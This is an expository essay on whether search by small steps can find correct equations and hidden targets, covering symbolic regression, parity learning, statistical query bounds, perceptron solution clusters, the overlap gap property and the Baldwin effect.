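The program found 23 of the 27 equations. For 13 of them the first formula it tried was correct, because the units allow only one product, so these say nothing about the error surface. Two of the four failures needed a square root or a cosine, which the program did not have. That leaves 12 informative equations. Durasevic and colleagues counted the local minima that the search reached for each equation, and how many of them were correct. Sorting those counts by the form of the equation gives a clear pattern:

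| Form of the equation | Equations | Local minima reached | Correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of powers | 6 | 71 | 68 |
| One sum or difference | 4 | 74 | 34 |
| Two sums | 2 | 75 | 0 |

For products, almost every starting point leads to a correct formula. For equations with one sum or difference, the results vary widely. In the law of heat flow through a slab, which contains the difference between two temperatures, only 2 of the 23 minima are correct. The two equations with two sums are the kinetic energy of an object moving in three dimensions, ½m(v² + u² + w²), and the centre of mass of two objects. The search never found either, although it had all the operations they need.

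The kinetic energy shows how this can happen even for a very simple law. A search could start at m × v², add m × u² and then add m × w². But if the mass is fixed and the three speeds are spread evenly between 1 and 5, v² + u² accounts for 67% of the variation in the energy, while v² + u × w accounts for 85%, because u × w correlates with both u² and w². A program that takes the best available step would therefore add the wrong term. Replacing u × w with u² afterwards would raise the loss, so the program would not make that change.

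Genetic programming found these two equations, but in only 2 and 3 runs out of 50, respectively. Durasevic and colleagues then tried 39 more equations without trigonometric functions. Their local search solved 28 and genetic programming solved 29. The comparison is not quite even, because the local search used the units and genetic programming did not. Still, the results show that strict improvement by small steps can find many textbook laws when checking units has already ruled out most of the candidates.

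### When a language model proposes the changes

Some recent programs ask a large language model to rewrite a candidate instead of changing symbols at random. Liu, Zhang and colleagues mapped the candidates these searches visit in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025). They used six tasks and six language models, including GPT-4o-Mini and DeepSeek-V3, and allowed up to 2,000 candidates per run. They treated two candidates as neighbours if a model had produced one from the other.

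Five of the tasks asked for a procedure, such as one for planning delivery routes. The sixth was symbolic regression, in which the program searched for a formula for bacterial growth. In the route-planning and packing tasks, about 80% of candidates typically had scores in the best fifth of the range. In the bacteria task, 98% of candidates were far from the best formula. Liu and colleagues call the best formula exceptionally difficult to reach, and suggest this is because small changes to a formula or its constants often change its performance greatly.

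That is plausible, but the 98% figure is evidence only that good formulas were rare, and rare formulas can still be easy to reach. The result also comes from a single regression task and models that are now old. A better model would propose different rewrites, so different formulas would be neighbours.

*Discovery under Hypothesis Redundancy* (2026) infers the shape of the surface from failures. In its tests, genetic programming recovered 96% of 72 synthetic equations but only 37% of 86 equations that the benchmark's designers had transformed to make them harder. The paper considers this consistent with a more deceptive surface. But a deceptive surface should lead to near misses that fit well, and the median R² on the transformed equations was about zero, so a typical result predicted no better than the average of the data. This looks more like a flat surface, unless the formulas fitted the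 training data and failed only on new points.

### Right form, wrong constants

A program can also find the correct form and reject it if it fits the constants poorly. Most equation-finding programs first propose a form, such as sin(b × x), then adjust its constants and score the form by the resulting loss.

Suppose the true law is sin(10x), with measurements from x = 0 to x = 10. The program tries the form sin(b × x) and adjusts b by following the slope of the loss downhill. It reaches b = 10 only if it starts between about 9.55 and 10.45. Elsewhere the loss mostly fluctuates around 1, and the program stops in the nearest dip. If it starts at b = 1, it therefore gives the correct form a loss of about 1. A formula that always predicts zero has a loss of 0.5, so the program would rank it above the correct form.

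Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, found this pattern in more complicated formulas. The right constants for a correct form often lay in a narrow basin among plateaus and poorer minima. A partly correct form, with a missing term or one wrong operation, could have several separate basins with similar errors. It can then score well with several sets of constants, while the correct form scores well only if the program finds the narrow basin. As a result, the partly correct form can rank higher even though the correct one has the lower minimum.

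To see how often poor fitting misled a search, they examined runs of LLM-SR, a program in which a language model proposes the forms, on 129 synthetic problems. They refitted the constants of the discarded formulas and of the best formula at the time. On average, 22% of the discarded formulas then had a lower loss than the one the program had kept. The average was 48% for materials science and 6% for physics, and the worst run reached 66%. The discarded formulas that fitted better were not necessarily correct.

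In a second test, Wang and colleagues compared ways of fitting the constants in 200 useful candidates from 20 problems. A method failed on a candidate if its error was more than three times the lowest error any method achieved. A standard slope-following method failed on 70% of the candidates when it started from one point, and on 54.5% when it started from several. Their own method failed on 9.5%. It solves directly for constants that only multiply or add, such as a and d in a × sin(bx + c) + d, and searches only for b and c. It also chooses starting points whose predictions differ, because distant constants can give the same curve, as sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) do.

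Better fitting removes one way the search can be misled, without changing the candidate space or the data. But even with the new method, none of the four programs tested found the exact form of more than 30% of the problems in any field.

### Which equations have a helpful slope?

The best evidence that error falls as an equation gets closer to the correct one comes from products of powers, a form many textbook laws have. Improving one exponent usually makes the whole formula fit the data better, and rescaling corrects the constant. Sums are more likely to mislead the search, because one wrong term can stand in for several missing ones. This difference was observed in a dozen equations with one set of moves, so the results might differ for a program that could add two terms at once.

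If an equation oscillates rapidly, the error surface is nearly flat in the constants, even when the equation has the right form. The surface is exactly flat for a parity function, which gives whether the number of ones in a chosen set of input bits is odd or even. It slopes much more for smooth laws such as Planck's, but a limited range of data can hide the slope, as it did while Wien's law fitted the available measurements.

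Most of these tests are also easier than discovery. Durasevic and colleagues used noise-free data and gave the program exactly the variables it needed, with their units. Kronberger and colleagues left out constants, and Wang and colleagues used synthetic problems with known variables. Planck had a similar advantage, because earlier work had shown that frequency and temperature enter the law through a single ratio. Someone who doesn't know which quantities matter must search a larger space of candidates, usually with noisy data.

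## Can a learner find the target when every wrong answer is equally wrong?

Imagine a lamp and a panel of 50 switches. Only three of the switches affect the lamp, which lights when an odd number of those three are on. A learner knows this rule but not which three switches matter, and has to identify them from random settings of the panel, each shown with the state of the lamp.

The lamp follows a parity function, with the switches as its input bits. Parity functions are the standard example of a flat surface, because a guess with two of the three switches right scores no better than one with none right.

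### Why every wrong guess scores 50%

Suppose the lamp depends on switches 4, 17 and 31, and the learner guesses 4, 17 and 32. Switches 4 and 17 add the same amount to both counts, so the learner predicts the lamp correctly whenever switches 31 and 32 are in the same position, which happens half the time when the switches are set at random.

The same is true of any two different sets of switches. At least one switch belongs to only one of the sets. Flipping it changes one parity and leaves the other alone, so the two parities agree either before the flip or after it, but not both. Flipping this switch pairs up all the possible settings of the panel, so the two parities agree on exactly half of them. Every wrong candidate therefore has an error rate of 50%, and the correct one has 0%.

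Mathematicians usually write the inputs and the answer as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. A parity is then the product of its relevant inputs, and the product of two different parities averages to 0. Functions with this property are called *orthogonal*, and the theorems below depend on parities being orthogonal.

### Twenty examples are enough to identify the switches

There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 ways to choose three switches from 50. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so the expected number left after m examples is 19,599 / 2^m. That is about 0.6 after 15 examples and 0.02 after 20. A learner who checked every choice against 20 examples would nearly always be left with only the right one.

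Much larger problems still require few examples. With 10 relevant switches among 1,000, there are 2.6 × 10²³ candidates, yet after 85 examples only 0.007 wrong candidates, on average, still fit the data. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, say that finding k relevant bits among n takes roughly k log n examples.

Candidates do score differently on a small sample. With 20 examples, about four wrong candidates should match the lamp at least 18 times. But they do so by luck, and a candidate with two correct switches is no more likely to be among them than one with none.

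### How much the slope depends on the target

A neural network's parameters vary continuously and its output can fall between a parity's two values, so it doesn't have to guess one parity at a time. Its loss might therefore have a useful slope even though the wrong parities all score the same. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved a limit on how useful that slope can be.

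Let h(x) be the correct answer for input x, and let p(x) be the network's output. Let g(x) be the list of numbers that describe how much p(x) changes when each of the network's constants changes slightly. If the loss is half the average squared error, its gradient is

average of p(x) g(x) − average of h(x) g(x).

Only the second term depends on the target. It measures how strongly h correlates with each component of g.

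Orthogonal candidates behave like perpendicular directions in space. An arrow of fixed length can't point strongly along many perpendicular directions at once, because by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of its shadows on them add up to at most the square of its length. In the same way, the squared correlations between one component of g and all the candidates add up to at most the average square of that component. If there are |H| candidates, the average one gets at most a 1/|H| share. Adding up the components gives the theorem:

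variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / |H|,

where G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of g. The result holds for any network design, and also for common losses used in classification.

For the lamp, the gradient typically varies with the target by at most G/140, since 140 is the square root of the number of candidates, 19,600. If any subset of the 50 switches could be the relevant one, there are 2⁵⁰ candidates and the limit falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ G. That is less than the rounding error when a computer stores a number of size G in the usual 32 bits.

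This is why gradient descent gets almost no information about the target here. If rounding removes the part of the gradient that depends on the target, the network takes the same step whichever switches are relevant. The theorem applies again at each later point, so the network ends up where it would have for nearly any other target, and a single output can match at most a few of those targets.

Sampling error also hides the signal. A program usually estimates the gradient from a limited number of examples, and the random error shrinks only with the square root of that number. So the program may need thousands of examples to detect the target in the gradient, even when 20 examples are enough to determine it.

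Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on the parity of a random subset of d bits. The networks were large enough to represent every such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d rose, and at about d = 30 the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time. The task is hard because the subset is unknown. A network designed for the parity of all the bits, for instance, can learn it.

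The problem also arises with continuous functions. An earlier theorem by Shamir covers targets that apply a fixed wave to an unknown weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient's variation across these targets becomes exponentially small as both the number of inputs and the size of the weights grow. The narrow basin around sin(10x) is a similar but milder problem. Waves in physics usually depend on three dimensions of space and one of time, so they seldom have enough inputs for the theorem to matter much.

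The variation is small but not zero, so to prove that gradient descent fails, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to assume that each gradient comes with an arbitrary error, though one much smaller than machine precision. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that their theorem leaves open whether *stochastic gradient descent* must fail. This is the usual way of training networks, and each step uses the gradient on one example or a small batch. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

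### The price of learning from averages

Kearns introduced a model in the 1990s that makes this difficulty precise. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys what researchers have since proved about it. In the *statistical query* model, the learner can request the average of some quantity over all examples, but not the examples themselves, and the reply may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. For example, it could query how often the lamp is lit when switch 4 is on. The answer is half the time, whether or not switch 4 affects the lamp. Each component of a full gradient is also an average of this kind.

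The Pythagorean argument limits what a query can achieve. If a query measures how well some function correlates with the lamp, at most 1/τ² candidates can have a correlation of τ or more with that function. For all the others, "zero" is an acceptable reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this to explain why parities are so expensive. With a tolerance of 0.1, one query tests at most 100 of the 19,600 candidates, so the learner may need nearly 200 queries. For queries of every kind, Reyzin gives a minimum of

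(dτ² − 1) / 2,

where d is the number of candidates that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. For the lamp that comes to 98.

A smaller tolerance τ reduces the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. Halving the tolerance divides the minimum number of queries by about four and multiplies the examples per query by four, so the total number of examples stays roughly proportional to the number of candidates. With 10 relevant switches among 1,000, a learner that uses fresh examples for each average needs on the order of 10²³ examples, although 85 would be enough to identify the answer.

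*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that researchers expect a standard fully connected network to need at least on the order of n^(k−1) gradient steps when k is 2 or more. They have proved this only under specific assumptions, such as noise in the gradient. For three switches (k = 3) among 50 (n = 50), n^(k−1) is 2,500.

### Solving for the switches

A learner who treats the examples as equations can avoid this problem. Let s₁ be 1 if switch 1 matters and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the others. Each example is then an equation in which the s values of the switches that are on add up to the state of the lamp, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

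Take a panel with three switches and these examples:

- Switches 1 and 2 on, lamp lit: s₁ + s₂ = 1.
- Switches 2 and 3 on, lamp lit: s₂ + s₃ = 1.
- All three on, lamp dark: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so switches 1 and 3 control the lamp.

This is *Gaussian elimination*, the school method for simultaneous equations. For 50 switches it needs slightly more than 50 examples and about 125,000 elementary steps, even if any of the 10¹⁵ subsets could be correct. It never compares candidates' losses, so it works even when every wrong candidate has the same loss. A method that uses the structure of the problem may therefore be fast even when the loss surface is too flat for methods that follow the slope.

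Noise takes away much of this advantage. If 10% of the lamp readings are wrong, a batch of 50 equations is free of errors only about once in 200 tries. A program can still find the answer by drawing new batches and testing each solution on further examples. With 500 switches, however, the chance that a batch of 500 equations is free of errors is about 10⁻²³, so this method becomes impractical. Yet 10% noise only about doubles the number of examples needed to identify the answer. Reyzin reports that it is widely believed that no efficient method exists for noisy parities in general, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes that rely on this belief.

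*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* presents a class of parity functions that was the first known class a program can learn efficiently from noisy examples but not from statistical queries. Reyzin calls the class artificial because the relevant bits must all be among the first few bits of the input.

Scientific measurements are always noisy, so noisy parity is the fairer comparison with science. If laws of nature behaved like parities of many quantities, switching methods might not help a learner find them.

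### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Barak and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can learn sparse parities, in which only a few of the bits matter. They used 10, 20 or 30 bits, with two, three or four of them relevant, and 15 main network designs. For every combination, and for batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, at least a fifth of the runs with a suitable step size reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Networks also learned parities of three bits among 50.

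The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Several findings count against random search on a flat surface as the explanation, although it would produce the same pattern. In a million runs, none succeeded much earlier than usual, whereas a random guesser is more likely to succeed on the first try than on any particular later one. The time to success depended mostly on the network's starting constants, not on which examples it saw. Making the network wider also helped less than adding more random guessers would.

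The network can make steady progress because its starting function, which isn't a parity, correlates very slightly with many parities, and this gives the loss a small slope. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a single artificial neuron that adds up its inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They score the neuron by how well its output correlates with the correct answer.

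When two of 51 inputs are relevant, the slope for a relevant input's weight has magnitude 0.056, while the slope for an irrelevant input's weight has magnitude 0.001 and the opposite sign. One accurate gradient is enough to pick out the two relevant inputs, even though this neuron could never compute their parity. With four relevant inputs, the magnitude falls to 0.001 for the relevant inputs and 0.00007 for the others. The number of examples needed to detect the difference rises from a few hundred to nearly a million.

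Barak and colleagues also analyse an idealised network whose progress is easy to follow. It divides the inputs into groups, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. Suppose there are three groups of 17 inputs, with one relevant input in each, and all the weights start at 1. Averaged over all possible inputs, the irrelevant weights don't move. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two relevant weights, so it equals 1/(1 − t) at time t.

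| Time | Relevant weights | Irrelevant weights | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 49.6% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 2% |

In the first half of the time, the relevant weights double, but the error falls by only about two percentage points because the other 16 inputs in each group still outweigh them. With larger groups, the plateau takes up even more of the time. Barak and colleagues prove that, as the number of inputs grows, this network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%. In their experiments, tracking the largest change in any weight since the start revealed gradual progress during the plateau.

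A level loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a search is only guessing. But the network still needed a lot of computation. Training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that increased with k, as the statistical query bound suggests, and the growth became steeper for larger n. A program that checks all 19,600 triples against 20 examples would finish in a fraction of a second.

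When Barak and colleagues reused a smaller set of examples, some networks first memorised the answers and only much later learned the rule, a delay called *grokking*. Researchers have since used sparse parity to test methods meant to shorten this delay, such as the modified gradient descent in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025).

### Gradient descent that imitates another program

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent can in principle learn anything that any efficient program can learn from examples. They start with a network whose constants are set so that it works like a computer. Each training step uses one example, and the resulting changes to the constants carry out the next steps of the program it imitates. The builder doesn't need to know the target. For example, a network built to imitate Gaussian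 elimination would learn parities quickly. The construction also tolerates some noise in the gradients.

They also proved that the result fails for gradients averaged over all examples if those gradients contain a modest amount of noise. The proof uses the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random. For the lamp, this average is 1/19,600, because two random triples correlate only if they are identical.

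Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that what gradient-based learning can do depends on the precision of the gradient as well as the batch size. In a batch of 100, changing one example typically shifts the average gradient by about a hundredth. A gradient recorded more finely than that still contains facts about individual examples, and a suitably built network can extract them. The method can imitate any learner if the batch size times the gradient's rounding step is less than 1/8. With a rounding step of 0.001, this allows batches of up to 124 examples. At the same precision, with batches far above a few million, the method can do no more than statistical queries can. Its power between those sizes is unknown.

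These theorems rule out a general proof that gradient descent can't find an isolated target on a flat surface. A proof that it fails has to restrict the starting network, the precision or the batch size. The theorems have little bearing on networks in ordinary use, which start from random constants, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a known algorithm with a network that imitates it. The starting network in their proof already contains a general method for solving the problem, and gradient descent supplies the examples and runs the method.

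### Large networks and landscapes without traps

A large enough network can also test every candidate at once. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes a network of many small parts, each computing the parity of k − 1 bits. The slope for each further input then shows whether adding that bit would complete the target. For the lamp, this takes 1,225 parts, one for every pair of switches, with a total of 3,675 hidden units. Each pair is tested with each of the 48 remaining switches, which makes 58,800 tests and covers each of the 19,600 triples three times. One gradient of only moderate precision is enough to find the answer.

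The same paper shows that a single neuron can find the target if the gradient is precise enough. A designer can instead use a large network with a less precise gradient, but that network is in effect a list of nearly all the candidates. Such a list is practical for three relevant bits but far too long for ten among 1,000.

A flat loss landscape can be hard to search even when the learner never has to go uphill to reach a better answer. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study *tree tensor networks*, which combine their inputs step by step along the branches of a tree. These networks can represent parities, so gradient descent can't learn all their possible targets efficiently. But Furman and colleagues prove that from any wrong setting of the constants, there is a continuous path to a lower loss that never goes uphill.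 If the constants are as small as possible for the function they compute, every local minimum is a correct solution.

They suggest that the trouble comes from nearly flat places where the slope is zero but a way down exists. One such place is the point where every constant is ½, so the network gives "odd" and "even" equal weight on every input. For the parity of n bits, moving a small distance r from that point lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). If r is 0.1, this bound is 10⁻⁹ times the constant for 16 bits and 10⁻³³ times the constant for 64 bits. A search could therefore stop making visible progress there without being in a trap.

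Furman and colleagues call this point "halfway" learned, but the network there always gives the same output, so the label seems to overstate what it has learned. They haven't proved that training usually passes near this point, or that other hard targets produce equally flat places, though they conjecture something similar. Their result does show that removing local minima is not enough to make a search efficient.

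### A proof about the worst case

Parities are hard for methods that rely on averages, but symbolic regression is hard in a broader sense. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that a fast method for every case would also solve a famously difficult number puzzle called *unbounded subset sum*. The puzzle is to decide whether numbers from a given list of whole numbers can add up to a target, using each as often as necessary. From 6, 10 and 15, you can make 31 (6 + 10 + 15) but not 29.

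To turn the puzzle into symbolic regression, Virgolin and Pissis use a data set with one measurement, in which the variables are 6, 10 and 15 and the result is 31. The only operation allowed is addition. A formula with zero loss exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If the program may also add a constant, they include a second measurement in which every value is zero, which forces the constant to be zero. Nobody knows a fast method for the puzzle, and most computer scientists think none exists, so the same goes for symbolic regression. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives another proof, based on the problem of finding the branching network with the lowest total weight that connects a given set of points.

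The proof concerns the hardest possible cases, which are very unlike problems in physics. No scientist would infer a law from one measurement, and a second measurement would refute most formulas that fitted the first by coincidence. The puzzle is also easy when the target is small, because a program can check the reachable totals one by one. It becomes hard only when the numbers have many digits, perhaps 50 or more, and the sum must match every digit. Physicists rarely measure anything to more than about a dozen digits.

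NP-hardness also isn't an objection to small steps in particular. It applies to every method, including whatever human theorists do, and they have found many laws. It doesn't imply that every wrong answer is equally wrong, either. The puzzle has plenty of near misses, such as 15 + 15, which is only 1 short of 31.

Similarly, Furman and colleagues argue that any neural network that can represent enough logical rules can also represent parities, so some of the targets it can represent must be hard to learn. Networks still learn many practical tasks well, so those tasks must have some helpful property that the worst cases lack.

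One such property of many laws of physics is that each relevant quantity gives some information about the result on its own. In the falling-stone measurements, the correlation between time and depth is 0.99, so a learner who had recorded 50 quantities would soon notice that time mattered. In the lamp problem, the correlation between any single switch and the lamp is exactly zero.

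## Does isolation by itself stop local search?

Premise 3, that correct theories are isolated from one another, does not by itself show that small steps can't reach them. Physicists who study random search problems have long believed that solutions scattered far apart are hard to find. One of the best tests of this belief is a very small neural network whose solutions are almost all isolated.

### A network with isolated solutions

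The *binary perceptron* has N inputs and N weights, and each weight is +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. With weights (+1, −1, +1) and inputs (+1, +1, −1), the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the output is −1. Given a list of random input sets and their required outputs, the learner searches for weights that produce all of those outputs. The loss is the number of wrong outputs, and each step flips the sign of one weight.

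*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) studies two versions. In the first, the required answers are random, and a large network almost always has a solution if there are fewer than 0.83 examples per weight. In the second, the answers come from a "teacher", which is another perceptron with hidden weights. The teacher version is closer to science because a single rule produced all the data.

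Suppose the teacher has 10,001 weights and the learner has 5,000 examples. For about 80 of the examples, the teacher's sum is +1 or −1, the closest it can come to zero. Flipping one weight changes each of these sums by 2 and reverses the sign of about half of them, so about 40 answers become wrong. The chance that a flip leaves all 80 answers right is about 1 in 2⁸⁰, and there are only 10,001 possible flips, so the teacher almost certainly has no correct neighbour.

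Typical solutions are just as isolated. In a large network, the nearest other solution differs in a fixed fraction of the weights. Mathematicians have proved this for the *symmetric* perceptron, a variant in which every sum must lie close to zero, and they expect it to hold for the original.

### Where the algorithms end up

Some local methods fail here. Simulated annealing, which accepts occasional steps uphill, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. But Baldassi and colleagues list four local algorithms that solve the version with random answers at up to 0.69 to 0.75 examples per weight, not far below the limit of 0.83. Their running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input. Two are very simple rules that adjust the weights after each example.

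To find out how this was possible, Baldassi and colleagues started from a solution that one of the simple rules had found. They flipped one weight at a time at random and kept only the flips that left every answer right. This walk reached solutions that differed from the first in a sizeable fraction of the weights, so the rule had found a solution in a large connected cluster. A solution picked at random almost never belongs to such a cluster, because these clusters hold a very small share of all solutions.

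They then built a search around this discovery. It scores a setting of the weights by an estimate of how many solutions lie nearby, rather than by the number of wrong answers. With this score, single flips led to a solution in nearly linear time, at least up to 0.65 examples per weight. The candidates and moves were the same as in simulated annealing, so the difference came from the score. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports the same combination of isolated solutions and accessible dense regions for weights with more than two values.

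Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that a wide cluster exists when there are few enough examples per weight. In the symmetric version, the cluster contains solutions that differ in every weight but are connected by a path of single flips that passes only through other solutions. They also give an algorithm that reaches the cluster in time proportional to N². It sets the weights in blocks, choosing each later block by a vote among the examples whose sums so far are furthest from where they should be. Because it builds up a solution in this way, it isn't local search in the strict sense.

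It was still possible that algorithms sometimes find isolated solutions too. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) study *stable* algorithms, whose output hardly changes after a tiny random change to the data. They prove that, in a large network, such an algorithm lands near a strongly isolated solution at most 84.2% of the time. A stable algorithm that nearly always finds some solution almost never finds an isolated one.

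To see where the 84.2% comes from, suppose the algorithm finds isolated solutions with probability S. After a tiny change to the data, its output is in nearly the same place, so that small region should usually contain exactly one solution. But two nearly identical settings tend to be right or wrong together. From this, Gong and colleagues calculate that the region contains at least two solutions with probability at least 2S²/9. This probability can't exceed 1 − S, so S is at most 0.842. They leave lowering the limit to zero as an open problem.

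Isolated solutions of the perceptron are therefore hard for stable algorithms to reach. The problem is still solvable because a few of its solutions aren't isolated.

### When only the teacher is left

For a scientist looking for a law, however, any other weights that fit the data are only nearly right. In the teacher version, the solutions in dense clusters predict new examples better than typical solutions do, but they still make mistakes. Above 1.245 examples per weight, the teacher is the only solution left.

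Local algorithms can find it even then. Baldassi and colleagues report that all four perform well except between about 1 and 1.5 examples per weight. So with 10,001 weights and somewhat more than 15,000 examples, they find the one correct setting among 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) gives more exact figures for a related algorithm. The data determine the teacher once there are 1.249 examples per weight, and the algorithm finds it once there are 1.493, about a fifth more. This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Gong and colleagues, which is about data that no teacher generated.

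The parity problem was much harder because its wrong candidates all score the same. The perceptron's error falls steadily as its weights approach the teacher's. If a fraction f of the weights is wrong, it misclassifies a fraction arccos(1 − 2f)/π of new inputs.

| Wrong weights | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 6% |
| none | none |

The teacher, like a = 5 in the stone formula, has neighbours that are very good although none is correct, and a local search needs such neighbours.

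### Gaps that stable algorithms can't cross

Mathematicians have found a condition stronger than isolation that stops many algorithms from finding solutions. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) first distinguishes weak clustering, in which nearly all solutions lie in clusters far apart, from strong clustering, in which all of them do. The symmetric perceptron has weak clustering at low densities, and algorithms find the solutions that lie outside those clusters.

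A problem has the *overlap gap property* if any two nearly optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between. Gamarnik's example is a club in which each pair of members has a 50% chance of knowing each other, and the task is to find a large group who all know one another. In a club of N members, the largest such group has about 2 log₂ N people. A simple method finds groups half that size, and nobody knows a fast method that does substantially better. Gamarnik's formula implies that in a very large club, any two such groups with 90% of the maximum size share either more than 85% of their members or less than 26%.

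A stable algorithm can't find such groups reliably, for the following reason.

1. Run the algorithm on the club and note the group it finds.
2. Redraw one pair's acquaintance at random, run it again, and continue until every pair has been through this.
3. The final club has nothing to do with the first, so its large groups share few members with the first group.
4. Each redraw changes a stable algorithm's answer only slightly. At some point its group would have to share, say, half its members with the first one, and no large group does.

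For the argument to work, the gap must hold between different versions of the club as well as within one, and for this problem it does. For groups only slightly larger than half the maximum, mathematicians use a form of the property that compares several groups at once.

Results of this kind, each for particular random problems, rule out several broad classes of algorithm:

- local algorithms, in which each part of the answer depends only on nearby data
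- algorithms whose output is a polynomial in the data, in some problems up to a degree of about N/log N
- approximate message passing, in which the variables repeatedly exchange estimates
- Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise, for running times proportional to N.

*Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) also covers a class of logic circuits. *Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026) lists recent extensions to online algorithms, which must decide each part of the answer before seeing all the data.

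The overlap-gap property doesn't make a problem hard for every method. Systems of parity equations have it, and Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Researchers mostly dismissed this exception because of its special algebra, until *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) gave a more ordinary one, finding the shortest route between two points in a random network. Two nearly shortest routes share either almost all their links or almost none, because routes that shared half would form a short loop near one end, and short loops are rare. Yet a fast method taught to undergraduates finds the shortest route. Even a polynomial of fairly low degree succeeds with probability close to 1, since the gap rules out only extremely high success rates, though later work has shown that in some problems it also rules out moderate ones. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026)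 treats the general link to hardness as disproved but accepts the results for particular classes of algorithm.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to laws of nature. Li and Schramm point out that the gap is suited to problems with several good solutions that a small change in the data can upset. They expect a hidden solution that generated the data to survive such changes, and a law does survive new measurements. But a hidden solution doesn't rule out a gap, since Gamarnik's list of problems with a gap includes finding a large group that someone has hidden in the club.

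### Choosing the neighbours

If exactly one candidate is correct, it is isolated under every move set, because it cannot have a correct neighbour. If several are correct, larger steps can make them neighbours, but they also increase the number of neighbours to check. For example, if a step may flip three of 10,001 weights, each setting has about 170 billion neighbours.

How a program encodes its candidates can matter as much as the size of its steps. Suppose the correct constant is 8, the loss is the distance from 8, and a program stores whole numbers as four binary digits. It has reached 7, which is 0111. Flipping one digit gives 6, 5, 3 or 15, which are all further from 8, so the program is stuck. To reach 8, which is 1000, it would have to flip all four digits. If a step adds or subtracts 1 instead, the program reaches 8 in one step.

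### How guessing turns a spike into a slope

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, changed a search space in a less obvious way. They simulated organisms that each had a neural net with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible nets was useful, so nothing guided evolution towards it.

Each connection had its own gene, which came in three forms. A 1 meant the connection was present, a 0 meant it was absent, and a ? meant the organism had a switch and could try it both ways. During its life, an organism set its switches at random again and again, and stopped if it found the good net. Its offspring inherited the genes but not the switch settings.

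Suppose an organism makes 1,000 guesses. If the genes it doesn't leave to learning are all correct, its chances are as follows.

| Genes left to learning | Average guesses needed | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | nearly 100% |

Each extra correct gene halves the number of guesses needed, so partly correct organisms now do better than others and natural selection can favour them. This advantage doesn't extend to the whole space, because an organism with even one wrong gene never succeeds. But if the three forms are equally common at the start, about one organism in 3,300 has no wrong gene, far more than one in a million. In the simulation, evolution never found the good net without learning, but organisms that learned found it after far fewer than 2²⁰ births.

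With a thousand organisms making a thousand guesses each, the search uses a million guesses in a single generation, about as many as there are nets. Hinton and Nowlan count organisms rather than guesses because, they argue, a guess takes far less time and energy than producing a new organism. The organism must also be able to recognise the good net when it finds it.

The slope levels off near the top, too. An organism with five switches left to learn nearly always succeeds, so there is little pressure to fix the last few genes. Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that the simulation's result was about the ability to learn. They dispute the usual reading, that it showed learned behaviour becoming innate.

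Refitting a formula's constants before scoring it works in a similar way, and it too makes each evaluation more expensive.

### Blending operators

Another way to create a slope is *continuous relaxation*, which replaces a choice between operators with adjustable weights. For example, Pitzer and Kronberger apply their blend of addition and multiplication throughout a fixed tree, and blend the variables as well. For a tree five levels deep with two operators and ten variables, the program adjusts 207 continuous numbers instead of choosing among more than 10²⁰ formulas.

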